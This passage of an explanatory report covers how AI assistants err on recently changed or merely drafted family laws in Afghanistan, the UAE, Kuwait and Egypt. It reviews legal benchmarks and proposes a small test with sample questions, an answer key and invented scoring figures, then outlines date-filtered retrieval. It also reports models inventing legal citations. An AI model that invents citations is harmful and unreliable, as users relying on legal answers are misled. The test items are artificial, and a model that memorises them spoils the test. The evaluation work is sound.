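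A woman whose husband is missing faces the gravest risk if she believes his absence has already ended the marriage and marries again. In 1970 a court in Farah sentenced a woman named Shaista and her second husband to two years in prison each, although her first husband had left twelve years before she remarried. When she appealed, the provincial court added two years to her sentence because her first husband had not yet turned 120. The civil code later removed that rule, but Afghan courts are again applying Hanafi law.

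She may still be able to end the marriage if her husband pronounces a *talaq* or agrees to a *khul*. Clark also found that some lawyers get around the decree, usually before a sympathetic judge. A local lawyer could tell her whether that is realistic in Herat and whether asking would expose her. If a primary court refuses her, she has one month to appeal under a timetable the Supreme Court announced in April 2026. Before explaining any of these options, the assistant should tell her that there may be no safe legal route. It should not rely on the old code to advise her to leave the house or file a petition.

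## Separating enacted law from drafts in the UAE, Kuwait and Egypt

The text of a law in the UAE, Kuwait or Egypt is usually easier to find than Afghanistan's Decree No. 18, but it is harder to tell whether the text is in force yet. An assistant that misses a newly passed law can wrongly tell a Kuwaiti family that it may register the marriage of a girl of 16. It can also mistake a draft for law and tell a Kuwaiti wife that she needs her husband's permission to leave the house, a rule that exists only in a 2025 proposal.

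### The UAE's personal status law of 2024

The UAE's president issued a new personal status law on 1 October 2024. According to the UAE government's official English text, *Federal Decree-Law No. (41) of 2024* (2024), it replaced Federal Law No. 28 of 2005 and took effect six months after publication in the gazette. Lawyers usually give the effective date as 15 April 2025, which fits publication in mid-October. Counting six months from the signature would give 1 April.

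A search for "Decree-Law No. 41" can return the wrong statute, because Federal Decree-Law No. 41 of 2022 is a separate civil law for non-Muslims, with no-fault divorce and joint custody. The 2024 law applies to citizens if at least one spouse is Muslim, and to foreign residents unless one of them insists on the law of their own country. Non-Muslim citizens can agree to use another law that the state permits. An assistant therefore has to ask about religion before it quotes an article, as in Iraq, and also about nationality.

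Much of the law on guardians resembles the Saudi code. The guardian of a Muslim bride makes the offer of marriage, she must consent, and a court can marry her to a suitable man if her guardian refuses (Articles 21, 24 and 26). But Article 18 has an exception that older sources are likely to lack. A Muslim woman who is not a UAE citizen needs no guardian if the law of her nationality doesn't require one. An adult Moroccan woman in Dubai can therefore marry without a guardian, while her Emirati colleague can't. Article 19 also requires a court's permission if a bride who has not been married before is more than 30 years younger or older than the groom. (The official translation has "virgin", which is narrower.)

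Custody changed more. Press accounts agree that it now lasts until 18 for both boys and girls, up from 11 for boys and 13 for girls under the 2005 law, and that a child can choose between the parents at 15. The effect on families who separated under the old law is less clear. Article 1 applies the new law to events after it took effect, and to earlier divorces and parentage disputes only if they had no final judgment. It doesn't mention pending custody suits, whereas the Saudi code covers any unfinished lawsuit. If a couple divorced in 2023 and their son has since turned 11, a UAE lawyer would have to say whether his birthday counts as a new event. An assistant that simply answers "until 18" may be right, but it hasn't addressed whether the new law applies to this family, which the mother's case depends on.

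The law also kept the regulations made under the 2005 law in force until the authorities issued new ones. The Federal Judicial Council introduced five in November 2025, so for some months courts probably applied the new statute using the old regulations on matters such as visits.

### How a new age of majority affects a marriage

On 1 January 2026, Khaleej Times' *UAE reduces age of majority to 18 years old in new decree* (2026) reported a new civil transactions law, the general statute on contracts and property. The law lowers the age of majority from 21 lunar years (about 20 years and four months) to 18 Gregorian years. It also lets minors aged 15 or older ask a court for permission to manage their assets.

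This can change the answer to a family law question, even though it is not a family law. Suppose an Emirati woman has no living father or grandfather and no son, and her only full brother is 19. Article 23 of the personal status law requires a guardian to have reached the age of majority but does not state the age. The decree that introduced the law refers courts to the civil transactions law for anything the personal status law does not specifically cover. If the age of majority comes from the civil transactions law, her brother was too young under the old rule, and Article 21 would have let her choose a guardian from a list of more distant relatives, including her uncles. Under the new rule, her brother comes first and she loses that choice.

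Nobody has amended Article 23, so someone who checked only the family statute would find nothing new. The new age may also determine whether a young man can witness a wedding, since Article 27 requires witnesses to be of age, and a guardian may have to hand over a 19-year-old's inheritance sooner. Khaleej Times gives neither the law's number nor its effective date, so its report shows that the government had issued the law, but not that the new age applied to a particular wedding in 2026.

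### Kuwait's marriage age of 18

Kuwait published Decree-Law No. 10 of 2025 in issue 1730 of its official gazette, Kuwait Alyoum (2025), on 16 March 2025. The decree replaced Article 26 of the 1984 personal status law. Arab Times' *Kuwait Raises Legal Marriage Age to 18 with New Decree-Law* (2025) reported that it took effect the same day and prohibits documenting or ratifying a marriage contract for anyone under 18. The earlier limits were 15 for girls and 17 for boys, according to International IDEA's *Landmark reforms raise marriage age to 18 and abolish ‘honour killing’ leniency* (2025).

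Kuwait has a separate personal status law for Ja'fari Shia, which Decree-Law No. 10 does not amend. Another decree-law in the same issue added the same ban to Article 15 of the Ja'fari law. The rule is now the same for both communities, but an assistant that cites Decree-Law No. 10 to a Shia family is citing the wrong decree-law.

The ban applies to registration. The wording that Arab Times quotes does not declare an unregistered marriage void, so International IDEA's phrase "minimum legal marriage age" is a little stronger than the text. The age limit applies on the day of registration, not the day of the wedding. A couple who married informally in January 2025, when the bride was 15, could not register the marriage in 2026 because she would still be under 18.

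On the same day, the gazette published the repeal of Article 153 of the Penal Code, which had let courts reduce the sentences of men who killed female relatives in the name of family honour. A woman thinking of defying her family may well ask a model about this, and if its knowledge ends in 2024, its answer would be that the leniency still exists. Even the correct answer is about how a court should sentence a killer, so she would learn little from it about how safe she is.

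### Kuwait's wider draft

In September 2025 a government committee finished a much larger revision of the 1984 law. According to Arab Times' *Kuwait moves to reform decades-old family law with new draft* (2025), the committee sent the draft to 13 government agencies for comment. The draft would make a marriage invalid without the woman's permission. After a separation, the mother would have first claim to custody and the father second, whereas the existing law ranks him well behind female relatives. A court could transfer a child to the father at age 12.

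Alhurra's *Kuwait Faces Major Overhaul of Personal Status Law* describes other disputed clauses in Kuwait's draft law. One would require a wife to have her husband's permission to leave the home. Others would tighten the custody rules for non-Muslim mothers and abolish the mandatory bequest, under which grandchildren inherit a share if their parent dies before the grandparent. Arij Hamada, a lawyer, told Alhurra that vague wording in the draft could harm wives and children. Another lawyer, Mishari Al-Ayada, sees the draft as a response to real problems in the courts, such as repeated custody disputes and maintenance rulings that are hard to enforce. He too wants clear texts, and a public debate before the draft becomes law.

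The draft also sets the marriage age at 18 but lets judges make exceptions. The March 2025 decree-law reportedly allows no exceptions. A model trained on material about both texts could merge them and wrongly tell a family that a judge can approve a marriage at 17, even while giving the correct minimum age and a recent source.

The draft does not appear to have become law. Kuwait International Law School still called it a project in the title of a December 2025 event, *A Panel Discussion about the New Kuwaiti Personal Status Law Project* (2025), and there is no report of its enactment up to early December 2026. The lack of a report is weaker evidence than a search of the gazette, but the Kuwaiti press would be unlikely to miss a law that rewrote most of the family code, and it covered several much smaller changes in 2026. An assistant should therefore answer from the 1984 law as amended,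 or from the Ja'fari law where that applies.

Arab Times wrote that the draft would go to parliament after the agencies had reviewed it, but the emir dissolved the National Assembly in May 2024, and the government has since made laws by decree. There may be no parliamentary vote, and a draft can become binding soon after a cabinet decision, so its status is worth checking again on the day the question is asked.

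The wording of news reports makes it easy to mistake a draft for enacted law. In its article on the draft, Arab Times wrote, "Previously, the father's custody rank was seventh under existing law". The word "previously" suggests that the draft has already replaced the law. A headline can be more misleading. Someone who read only the headline of Al Amir's *Kuwait abolishes law allowing kidnappers to escape punishment by marrying their victims* would think the repeal was complete, but Al Amir reported in the first sentence that Kuwait had approved a draft law.

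### Smaller Kuwaiti changes in 2026

While the large draft was pending, the government changed the rules on family matters through other statutes. The table's entry on parentage comes from Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues New Law Regulating Lineage Claims and Name Corrections* (2026), and its entry on shared homes comes from Arab Times' *Kuwait Amends Civil Code to Protect Residents in Jointly Owned Homes* (2026).

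| Text | Reported | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decree-law on lineage claims and name corrections | April 2026 | Published in the gazette | Introduces DNA testing in disputes about parentage |
| Decree-Law No. 121, amending Civil Code Article 830 | October 2026 | Issued | Lets courts delay the division of a shared home, which could help a widow who co-owns it with other heirs |
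| Family court law | 10 November 2026 | Draft that the cabinet has approved | Would let a mother with custody obtain her child's documents without a court ruling |
| Amendment to the Notarization Law | 30 November 2026 | Issued, with effect six months after publication | Requires a course before marriage and reconciliation steps before registering a divorce |

The last two rows are the most likely to mislead someone this winter. Kuwait's justice minister, Nasser Al-Sumait, told the state news agency that a mother with custody should not have to sue to get her child's papers (Kuwait News, 2026). The draft family court law would let her renew the child's passport or move the child to another school in Kuwait on her own authority. The cabinet approved the draft that day, but it was not yet law. A mother who goes to the passport office in December because an AI assistant told her about the new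 rule may find that she still needs a court ruling.

The notarization amendment has passed but does not apply yet. Arab Times' *Road to 'I do' gets a classroom detour* (2026) describes the new steps for couples, and Al-Anba (2026), a Kuwaiti newspaper, reports the six-month delay. If the gazette carried the text at the end of November, the course becomes compulsory around the end of May 2027. It would then be required for an autumn wedding but not for one in January, so an assistant that records only whether the amendment passed would get one of these cases wrong.

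### Egypt's bills and the law of 1929

Egypt's government wants to replace five family statutes with one. The cabinet approved a separate bill for Christians on 22 April 2026, according to Al Manassa's *Government approves draft Family Law for Christians, refers it to parliament* (2026). It approved the bill for Muslims a week later but said the bill remained open to amendments, according to Cairo Governorate's *Government approves draft Family Law, says it remains open to amendments* (2026). *Egypt dispatch* (Gomaa, 2026) reports that both bills went to the House of Representatives on 25 May.

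The bill for Muslims has 355 substantive articles. It would move the father to second place in the order of custody and let a parent without custody have the child overnight. Current law allows that parent only short visits in public places. A divorce would have no legal or financial effect until the husband registered it. The bill for Christians would give men and women equal shares of an inheritance.

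Women's rights advocates object that under the proposals, a mother who remarries would lose custody when her child turned seven. Conservative commentators object to a clause that would let a wife annul the marriage within six months if her husband had lied about his social status. The government has said it will accept changes, so any version parliament passes may differ from every summary written in 2026.

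Gomaa makes clear that these are drafts, but some sentences would mislead anyone who read them in isolation, such as "Women can explicitly condition the marriage on their right to work". A model learns from such sentences, and a search system may return that paragraph without the introduction. The more a bill is debated, the more text of this kind there is. With a later training cutoff, a model could therefore omit fewer laws but present more drafts as law, though none of the experiments described earlier tested this.

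Several reports from the autumn establish where the bills stood:

- On 11 September, Veto (2026), an Egyptian newspaper, reported that the parliamentary session had ended without a debate on them.
- On 22 September, Abla El-Hawary, a member of the House's legislative committee, told Veto that the committee had the personal status bill but had not begun to study it. She denied rumours that the government had withdrawn it.
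- On 13 October, Al-Shorouk (2026) ran the headline that all three personal status bills were now before House committees.

No vote has been reported since then. The old statutes apply until parliament passes a new law and the gazette publishes it. Al-Dostor (2026), another Egyptian newspaper, explained on 19 September that Article 20 of Law No. 25 of 1929, as amended by Law No. 4 of 2005, ends women's custody when the child turns 15. The judge then lets the child choose whether to stay with the same carer, which a boy may do until he comes of age and a girl until she marries.

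Suppose a divorced mother in Cairo has a ten-year-old son, and his father demands to have him for the weekend. An assistant that treats the bill as law would tell her that the father is entitled to this. She might hand the boy over because she believes she has to. Gomaa points out that the state would need a way to prevent a parent from abducting a child during an overnight stay. The same mistake could lead a Coptic woman to believe that the law already gives her the same inheritance as her brother, and she may then turn down a settlement that is better than what a court would award.

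### Checking a headline against the gazette

Five details separate a draft from a law, and a researcher can usually look for them in this order:

1. The law's number and the gazette issue that carried it. A bill has neither. "The 2026 law", with a year and no number, is a warning.
2. The date of publication. Newspapers often date a law from the cabinet's approval or the ruler's signature instead.
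3. The clause on entry into force. Kuwait's marriage-age rule applied at once, but the UAE's family law applied after six months.
4. The repeal clause, which identifies the statute or article that the new text replaces. It also shows which rule still applies if the new text turns out to be a draft.
5. The official text of the article that answers the question, because a summary may leave out an exception such as the UAE's rule for foreign brides.

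A draft can contain a repeal clause and a clause on entry into force, so these don't show that a document is law. Only the gazette issue and its date show that. If the gazette isn't online or can't be searched, a recent, dated statement from a legislator or ministry that the bill is still pending is a good substitute.

On 10 September 2026, Al-Dostor published an article headlined *قانون الأحوال الشخصية الجديد 2026* ("The new Personal Status Law 2026"). The rest of the headline mentions the main expected amendments and the rights of spouses and children, but it gives no law number. The article cites no gazette issue or publication date, and it opens with Egyptians waiting for parliament to discuss the bill. These details are enough to classify the bill as a draft on that date.

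An assistant answering in December also has to check what has happened since. The latest report, from 13 October, has the bills in committee, so no period for entry into force has begun. The bill would replace five existing laws according to Cairo Governorate, which means that those laws still stand. The official text to look up is therefore Article 20 of the 1929 law. (The day after its own explanation that the old law still applied, Al-Dostor ran another story under the headline *قانون الأحوال الشخصية 2026*, "Personal Status Law 2026", about new conditions for marriage.)

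The mother in Cairo should hear that, under current law, her son's father has no right to overnight stays unless a court order or an agreement in her case provides for them. She should also hear that a bill before the House could change this, and when someone last checked.

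## Testing a model for out-of-date legal answers

An assistant that tells the mother in Cairo her ex-husband has no right to overnight visits may know Egyptian law or may have guessed right on a yes-or-no question. To find out how often a model gives superseded rules, a developer needs many questions whose answers depend on the date, and a way to tell outdated answers from other mistakes. The closest controlled test of this kind is on German law.

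### 312 questions on German statutes

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used the language model Gemini 3 Pro Preview to write questions about six German statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act. They took the old and new versions of each provision from a private website, because Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past law. Gemini compared two consecutive versions and, if the amendment changed someone's rights, duties or deadlines, wrote a case in which the two versions should lead to different results.

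Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then checked all 697 questions and accepted 312. They rejected questions where the amendment had only changed the wording, where both versions led to the same outcome, or where the model answer contained legal errors. Without this check, more than half the questions in the test would have been faulty.

The accepted questions are of three types:

- **Amendments after the cutoff (115 questions).** In February 2025 a tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease. The email is valid, because the law has accepted objections in text form since 1 January 2025. Before that, the tenant had to object in writing.
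- **Older law, one provision (113 questions).** In March 2017 a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking a judge who is available. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment of August 2017 would have allowed it.
- **Older law, several provisions (84 questions).** An auditor makes a negligent mistake in March 2020 that costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, the limit at the time, though the current limit of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

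ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ends before November 2024, answered the questions on later amendments. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered the questions on older law. Each model answered under four conditions: from memory, with web search, and with each of two retrieval systems that supplied only provisions in force on the date in the question. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored every answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version of the law it applied.

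The table gives the share of the 115 questions on later amendments that earned full marks.

| Condition | Model | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| Memory | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Web search | ChatGPT-5.1 | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| Web search | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Date-filtered retrieval, by similarity | ChatGPT-5.1 | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
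| Date-filtered retrieval, by similarity | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |
| Date-filtered retrieval, by table of contents | ChatGPT-5.1 | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| Date-filtered retrieval, by table of contents | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |

### Right outcomes without knowledge of the law

ChatGPT-5.1 could easily have scored 40% from memory through a mixture of outdated answers and lucky guesses, without knowing any of the new law. The questions are chosen so that the old law gives a different result, so a model that always applied the old law correctly would score close to zero. But many of the questions have only two possible answers, and guessing would get about half of those right.

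The other scores point the same way. ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks for the outcome on 46 questions, but for the version on only 16, for the provisions on 4 and for the reasoning on none. At least 30 of its 46 right outcomes therefore came with a faulty account of which version applied. (Its reasoning did earn partial credit, with an average of about 0.2.)

A correct answer based on wrong reasoning can do harm later. For example, a model might tell a 23-year-old Saudi woman that she can get a passport without her father's permission because she is over 18. The answer is right for her, but her unmarried 19-year-old sister would conclude that she can do the same, when the minimum age is actually 21.

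Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 questions and reached the right outcome on 28 (30%) of the 93 it answered. ChatGPT-5.1 refused none. This makes Claude look more cautious, but the refusals are hard to interpret. The prompt told the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided and to give a fixed refusal if these were insufficient, but the memory condition provided no texts. A model that followed the prompt literally would have refused every question. The counts therefore partly reflect how each model handled that instruction, and a better test would allow "I don't know" as an answer.

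### Web search and older law

Web search helped with later amendments, but much less reliably than date-filtered retrieval, and on older law it sometimes didn't help at all. On the 113 questions about one older provision, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome 50% of the time from memory, 47% with web search, and 73% with date-filtered retrieval. In the same order, the figures were 37%, 40%, and 50% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 35%, 64%, and about 80% for Claude Opus 4.5.

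Prior and colleagues also compared questions set before 30 October 2014 with questions set after it. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the earlier questions. The other conditions showed no significant difference. A likely reason for the gap is that most web pages about a statute describe the current text, and search systems tend to favour recent pages. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, adding a newer date to an otherwise unchanged passage made language models rank it higher. But the paper doesn't report which pages the models read, so this explanation is unconfirmed. DeepSeek V3.2 had no search tool of its own and worked from snippets that a script fetched, which may explain some of its poor results.

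The weakness on older law also matters for family questions. An asylum lawyer may need to know what permission a Saudi woman needed to travel in 2018. If a web search returns the current rule, the woman's true account of why she could not leave openly will look false.

The German results have several limits. German federal law is well documented, so a model may know less about a Kuwaiti decree. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models tested, and the newer models may do better. Every question states a date, which the retrieval systems used as a filter, but someone asking about her own passport will rarely give one. The automated scoring also introduces error. When a legal expert independently scored 192 of the answers, agreement with the automated scores was good on outcomes (0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but only moderate on the provisions cited (0.55). Agreement was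 also lower for answers from memory or web search than for answers from retrieval. The percentages for outcomes are therefore more reliable than the others. None of these limits could plausibly explain a gap of at least 43 points between memory and date-filtered retrieval.

### Separating knowledge of dates from use of them

A wrong answer in the German test may mean that the model didn't know the amendment, misread the dates in the case, or failed to connect the two. LexKairos, the Chinese benchmark described earlier, tests these abilities separately. Li and colleagues wrote 3,800 questions in nine tasks:

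- Three tasks are about statutes: the two on versions in force described earlier, and one on when a version took effect.
- Four are about the events in a case. The model has to identify how two events relate in time, count the days between them, put four events in order, or find the events nearest to a given one.
- Two are about deadlines: whether a legal right has expired, and whether a plaintiff has sued too late.

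With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash counted days and ordered events correctly about 98% of the time, but they were correct only 69% and 74% of the time on whether a right had expired. Their difficulty was therefore mostly with the legal rule and its application, and very little with date calculations. There are only 289 deadline questions, but the same distinction arises in Saudi family law. A model may correctly count back two years from the day a wife files her claim but not know that the code limits her maintenance arrears to those two years.

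A model may also know the dates of a law and still apply the wrong version. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts and claims from Chinese civil judgments and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. The courts had applied the Civil Code of 2021 in half the cases and earlier statutes in the other half. Every model scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. Between 69% and 94% of the errors, depending on the model, came from applying the new code where an earlier statute governed.

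The same models did well when Huang and colleagues asked about the law in isolation. They identified whether a provision came from the new code or an earlier statute at least 88% of the time, and correctly answered over 80% of general questions about when new law applies to old events. A quiz on effective dates would not have revealed the problem. Adding a mild hint about changes in the law to the prompt raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%. For some models, much of the problem is therefore a failure to apply knowledge they already have.

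This fault is the opposite of staleness, and one model can have both. These nine models would score highly on a test that covers only today's law.

Amendments that change a legal rule are more worth testing than those that change only its wording. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 13 models real cases together with the relevant sections of Thai law, either as they stood on the day of the judgment or as they stand now. Where an amendment had changed the rule, using the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10. Where it had changed only the wording, using the current text made no difference. For example, a 2025 amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in the section on dividing property after a divorce, but each side still gets half. Scores on cases whose sections had never changed moved by just 0.01 points, so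 it is unlikely that something other than the law caused the drop.

A test can also go out of date. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked a benchmark they had built on the Thai statutes of 2024, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the current text, including one to the section on the age of marriage. Most legal benchmarks ignore time, and only 10 of the 53 they examined give a date for every question. They concluded that none of the 53 grades a model on which version of the law it uses, but two on their list do, the tests by Prior and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues.

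### Arabic legal benchmarks

No known test checks models for superseded rules in Saudi, Iraqi, Afghan or Gulf family law. One may exist, particularly for Iraq or Afghanistan, but the main survey of the field, *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that such tests are at least rare. It reviews more than 40 Arabic benchmarks, including two on law, one Saudi and one Moroccan, and lists testing over time among the gaps.

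*ArabLegalEval* (Hijazi, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2024) presents the Saudi benchmark, a set of 10,583 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote from documents of the Ministry of Justice and the Bureau of Experts. The Bureau also publishes the family code, so some questions may well concern family law, but Hijazi and colleagues don't break them down by subject. The best model, GPT-4o, got 79% right. The Thai audit found neither dates nor statute versions in this benchmark. If a question concerns a rule that Saudi Arabia has changed since 2024, a model that gives the current law will be marked wrong.

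Later Arabic work has mostly studied other questions. *ALARB* (Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,344 Saudi cases, all from commercial courts. GPT-4o predicted the verdict correctly in 39% of the cases it tried when given only the facts, and in 46% when also given the articles the court had cited. Even with the right text, it was wrong or only partly right more than half the time. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (2025) covers one branch of personal status law, but a model that can divide an estate under classical rules may still not know which state's code applies or when it took effect.

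*Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives* (Shibli, Alhothali and Alharigy, 2026) is the closest match in subject. It used 200 invented Saudi divorce cases to test whether search methods could find the articles each judgment cited, among the 252 articles of the family code and the 129 of the evidence law. The best ordinary method usually ranked a correct family article first or second but almost never found the evidence articles. Splitting each story into its disputed issues before searching made the evidence articles much easier to find. But in one case about WhatsApp messages, neither approach put the article on digital evidence in the top ten, and such messages may be the only proof a wife has of a divorce. The test includes only one version of each law, so a system could get a perfect score without being able to choose between versions.

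*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) is closer in method. It tested three free models with 60 questions on the Saudi data protection law and 60 on its European counterpart, the GDPR, each in Arabic and English. The models had to name the article that governs a given matter. They were right 94% to 100% of the time on the GDPR and 7% to 40% on the Saudi law. One model did slightly better in Arabic and two did slightly better in English, but these differences were within the margin of error.

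Two kinds of trick question from Alrajeh would carry over well to family law. One asks about an article that Saudi Arabia has repealed, and two of the four answers gave it a subject as if it were still in force. Four answers are far too few to estimate a rate, but the question is easy to copy. The other kind asks which article of the law sets a deadline that is actually in the implementing regulations, and the models made up a citation in six of nine answers. A similar question could ask which article of the Saudi family code lets a woman request a new guardian before she has a suitor. The right answer is that the 2025 regulation does this, not the code.

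### How to build a small test

A developer can build a useful test with a few dozen legal changes and the help of a lawyer from each country.

1. **Pick changes with firm dates.** Each needs an official text or a reliable account of the rule before and after. The reported Saudi change of 2021 on living alone should stay out, because nobody has produced the decree. The list should include rules that became looser and rules that became stricter, and more than one kind of change. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) distinguishes seven, among them outright repeal, implicit repeal by a later text, correction of an error, and a supplement to an existing rule. The UAE's new age of majority, which changes who can be a guardian without amending the family law, would be a good hard case.
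2. **Write two questions for each change,** one set before it and one after. They should differ only in the date and have different answers. Both dates should be well away from the transition, unless the test is about the transition itself.
3. **Add rules that have not changed as controls.** Some should be rules that the news makes it easy to think have changed, such as the guardian's role in Saudi marriages or the subject of a pending Egyptian bill.
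4. **Have a local lawyer check every question and answer.** The German reviewers' rejection rate shows how much this can catch.
5. **Ask in Arabic, Dari and English.** The facts and the law must be the same in each version. Alrajeh's result suggests that the choice between Arabic and English may matter little, but it comes from data protection law and doesn't cover Dari.
6. **Ask again without the date.** Real users seldom give one, and the Vietnamese test showed that a date can change the answer. An undated question should get the rule in force on the day of the test.
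7. **Record the conditions:** the exact model, the day, and whether it could search. Each question needs a fresh conversation, so that an earlier question doesn't give away that the law has changed.

The questions below follow this design. The last two rows are controls.

| Rule | Question | Set before the change | Set after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi passport | Can a woman of 23 get one without her guardian's permission? | March 2018: no | March 2026: yes |
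| Saudi guardianship | Can a woman with no current suitor ask a court to replace her guardian? | March 2024: no | March 2026: yes |
| Kuwaiti marriage | Can a couple register their marriage if the bride is 16 and the groom 25? | January 2025: yes | January 2026: no |
| Afghan separation | Can a court end a marriage because the husband left four years ago and sends no money? | March 2019: yes | October 2026: no |
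| Saudi marriage | Can a woman of 23 marry without a guardian, or a court in his place? | March 2021: no | March 2026: no |
| Egyptian custody | Does a divorced mother who has not remarried keep custody of a son of 14? | March 2024: yes | November 2026: yes |

Each column of answers has as many yeses as noes, so a model that always answers "no" scores no better than chance. The model should also explain its answer, because "yes" alone doesn't show which rule it applied.

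### Scoring the answers

When a question concerns a date after the law changed, the scorer puts each answer into one of four groups. A *current* answer gives the rule in force on that date. A *superseded* answer gives the earlier rule. An *otherwise wrong* answer matches neither rule, such as one with an invented age limit. An *abstention* gives no rule. An answer that gives the old rule and adds that the law may have changed still counts as superseded, but the scorer should note the warning separately because it might prompt the user to check.

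For questions set before a legal change, the error to look for is applying the later rule. These results need to be counted separately from the first set, because a combined total would hide whether a model uses old rules after a reform or applies new rules to cases they don't govern.

Suppose a test covers 40 rules that have changed, and a model gives these answers to the questions set after each change. All figures are invented.

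| Answer | Number | Share of all 40 | Share of the 35 attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 18 | 45% | 51% |
| Superseded | 14 | 35% | 40% |
| Otherwise wrong | 3 | 7.5% | 9% |
| Abstained | 5 | 12.5% | – |

The model gave a superseded rule in 35% of all its answers, and in 40% of those where it gave a rule. The first figure estimates how often someone who asks about a changed rule will get the old one. The second estimates how likely any rule they get is to be out of date. The two figures can differ widely when a model often abstains. A second invented model with 6 current answers, 14 superseded answers and 20 abstentions would also have an overall rate of 35%, but 70% of the rules it gave would be out of date.

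The control questions, which cover unchanged rules, help to interpret the abstentions. The first model declined 12.5% of the questions about changed rules. If it declines a similar share of the controls, its abstentions don't depend on whether the law has changed. A model that could partly identify which rules were out of date would decline more often on the changed ones. The controls also show whether a model overstates reforms.

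Scoring the questions in pairs reduces the credit for lucky guesses, because the model gets credit for a change only if it answers both the earlier and the later question correctly. Guessing by coin toss would get half of the individual questions right but only a quarter of the pairs. A model that always gave the new rule would get no pairs right, because it would miss every earlier question.

A test of this size can reveal a serious problem, but it can't rank similar models. With 14 superseded answers out of 40, the true rate for changes of this kind could plausibly be between 22% and 50%. Asking the same 40 questions in three languages doesn't produce 120 independent results, because a model that has never learned of a Kuwaiti decree will probably get it wrong in all three. Reporting each language separately is better, and a more precise result requires testing more legal changes.

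Testers need to check the answer key against the official gazettes before each new run. If Egypt's parliament passes the family bill with a different custody age, the last row of the sample will no longer be a control, and its answer for later dates may have to change.

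## Retrieving the provision in force on the right date

A developer whose model fails a test for outdated law can retrain the model or supply the relevant law with each question. Supplying the law works well only if the system searches by date as well as by topic. For example, a Kuwaiti couple who want to register their marriage need Article 26 of the personal status law, but a collection of legal texts may hold two versions of that article, and only one applies to them.

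### Why similar wording is a poor guide

An ordinary retrieval system uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Two versions of an article often differ by one figure or phrase, so their embeddings are nearly identical, and they usually share an article number too. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, give the example of Article 219 of the French tax code, which set the standard rate of corporation tax at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. A search for the 2018 rate matches all five versions about equally well.

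Many systems store only the current text, so they cannot answer questions about past law. Cymbler and colleagues tested 11 models on 209 questions about past French tax rules. On average, the models gave the right article and figure 3.0% of the time from memory, 2.7% when given the current text of the right article, and 98.3% when the system searched a store of dated versions.

The two low figures are largely due to how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that a model had answered from memory in four tries, and any whose answer still appeared in the current text (though they missed one). The 98.3% is more informative, because the system had to find both the article and the version. But 84% of the questions named the article, and a woman asking about her passport will rarely name it.

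### From the question to the full text

A retrieval system that respects time works in five steps:

1. Extract the as-of date from the question.
2. Identify the statute.
3. Discard every provision whose validity window excludes that date.
4. Rank what remains by how well it fits the question.
5. Answer from the full text of the best matches.

Prior and colleagues built two German systems in which a simple text pattern picked out the date and the language model named the statute. One system then used embeddings to find the six closest passages, while the other had the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The two systems performed about equally well. When the researchers removed the date filter on a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially, so the filter seems to matter more than the method of selecting passages.

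The German system that used embeddings used the six passages only to locate the paragraphs they came from, and the model read those paragraphs in full. Reading the full text matters because a passage can leave out a condition. For example, a passage from Article 55 of the Saudi code might state that a wife who refuses to live in the marital home loses maintenance, but omit the words "without a legitimate excuse".

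Very long articles are an exception. Cymbler and colleagues found that giving models the full text distracted them, but cutting it off at 6,000 characters removed the correct figure from a few articles. They instead supplied the start of each article and the passages most relevant to the question, up to 8,000 characters.

The French system first finds up to five articles and then picks the version of each that was in force on the relevant date. This works if an article keeps its number when it is amended. But when the UAE replaced its whole 2005 law in 2025, the numbering restarted, so Article 23 of the new law may not correspond to Article 23 of the old one. Filtering by date before searching for articles avoids this problem.

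### The date filter

If *d* is the as-of date, the system keeps a provision only if

*start* ≤ *d* < *end*

where *start* is the day the provision took effect and *end* is the day it ceased to apply. A provision still in force has no end date, and the system treats its end as infinitely far away.

Kuwait's marriage rule has two versions:

| Version of Article 26 | Start | End | Minimum age to register a marriage |
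|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1984 | 16 March 2025 | 15 for girls, 17 for boys |
| Current | 16 March 2025 | None | 18 |

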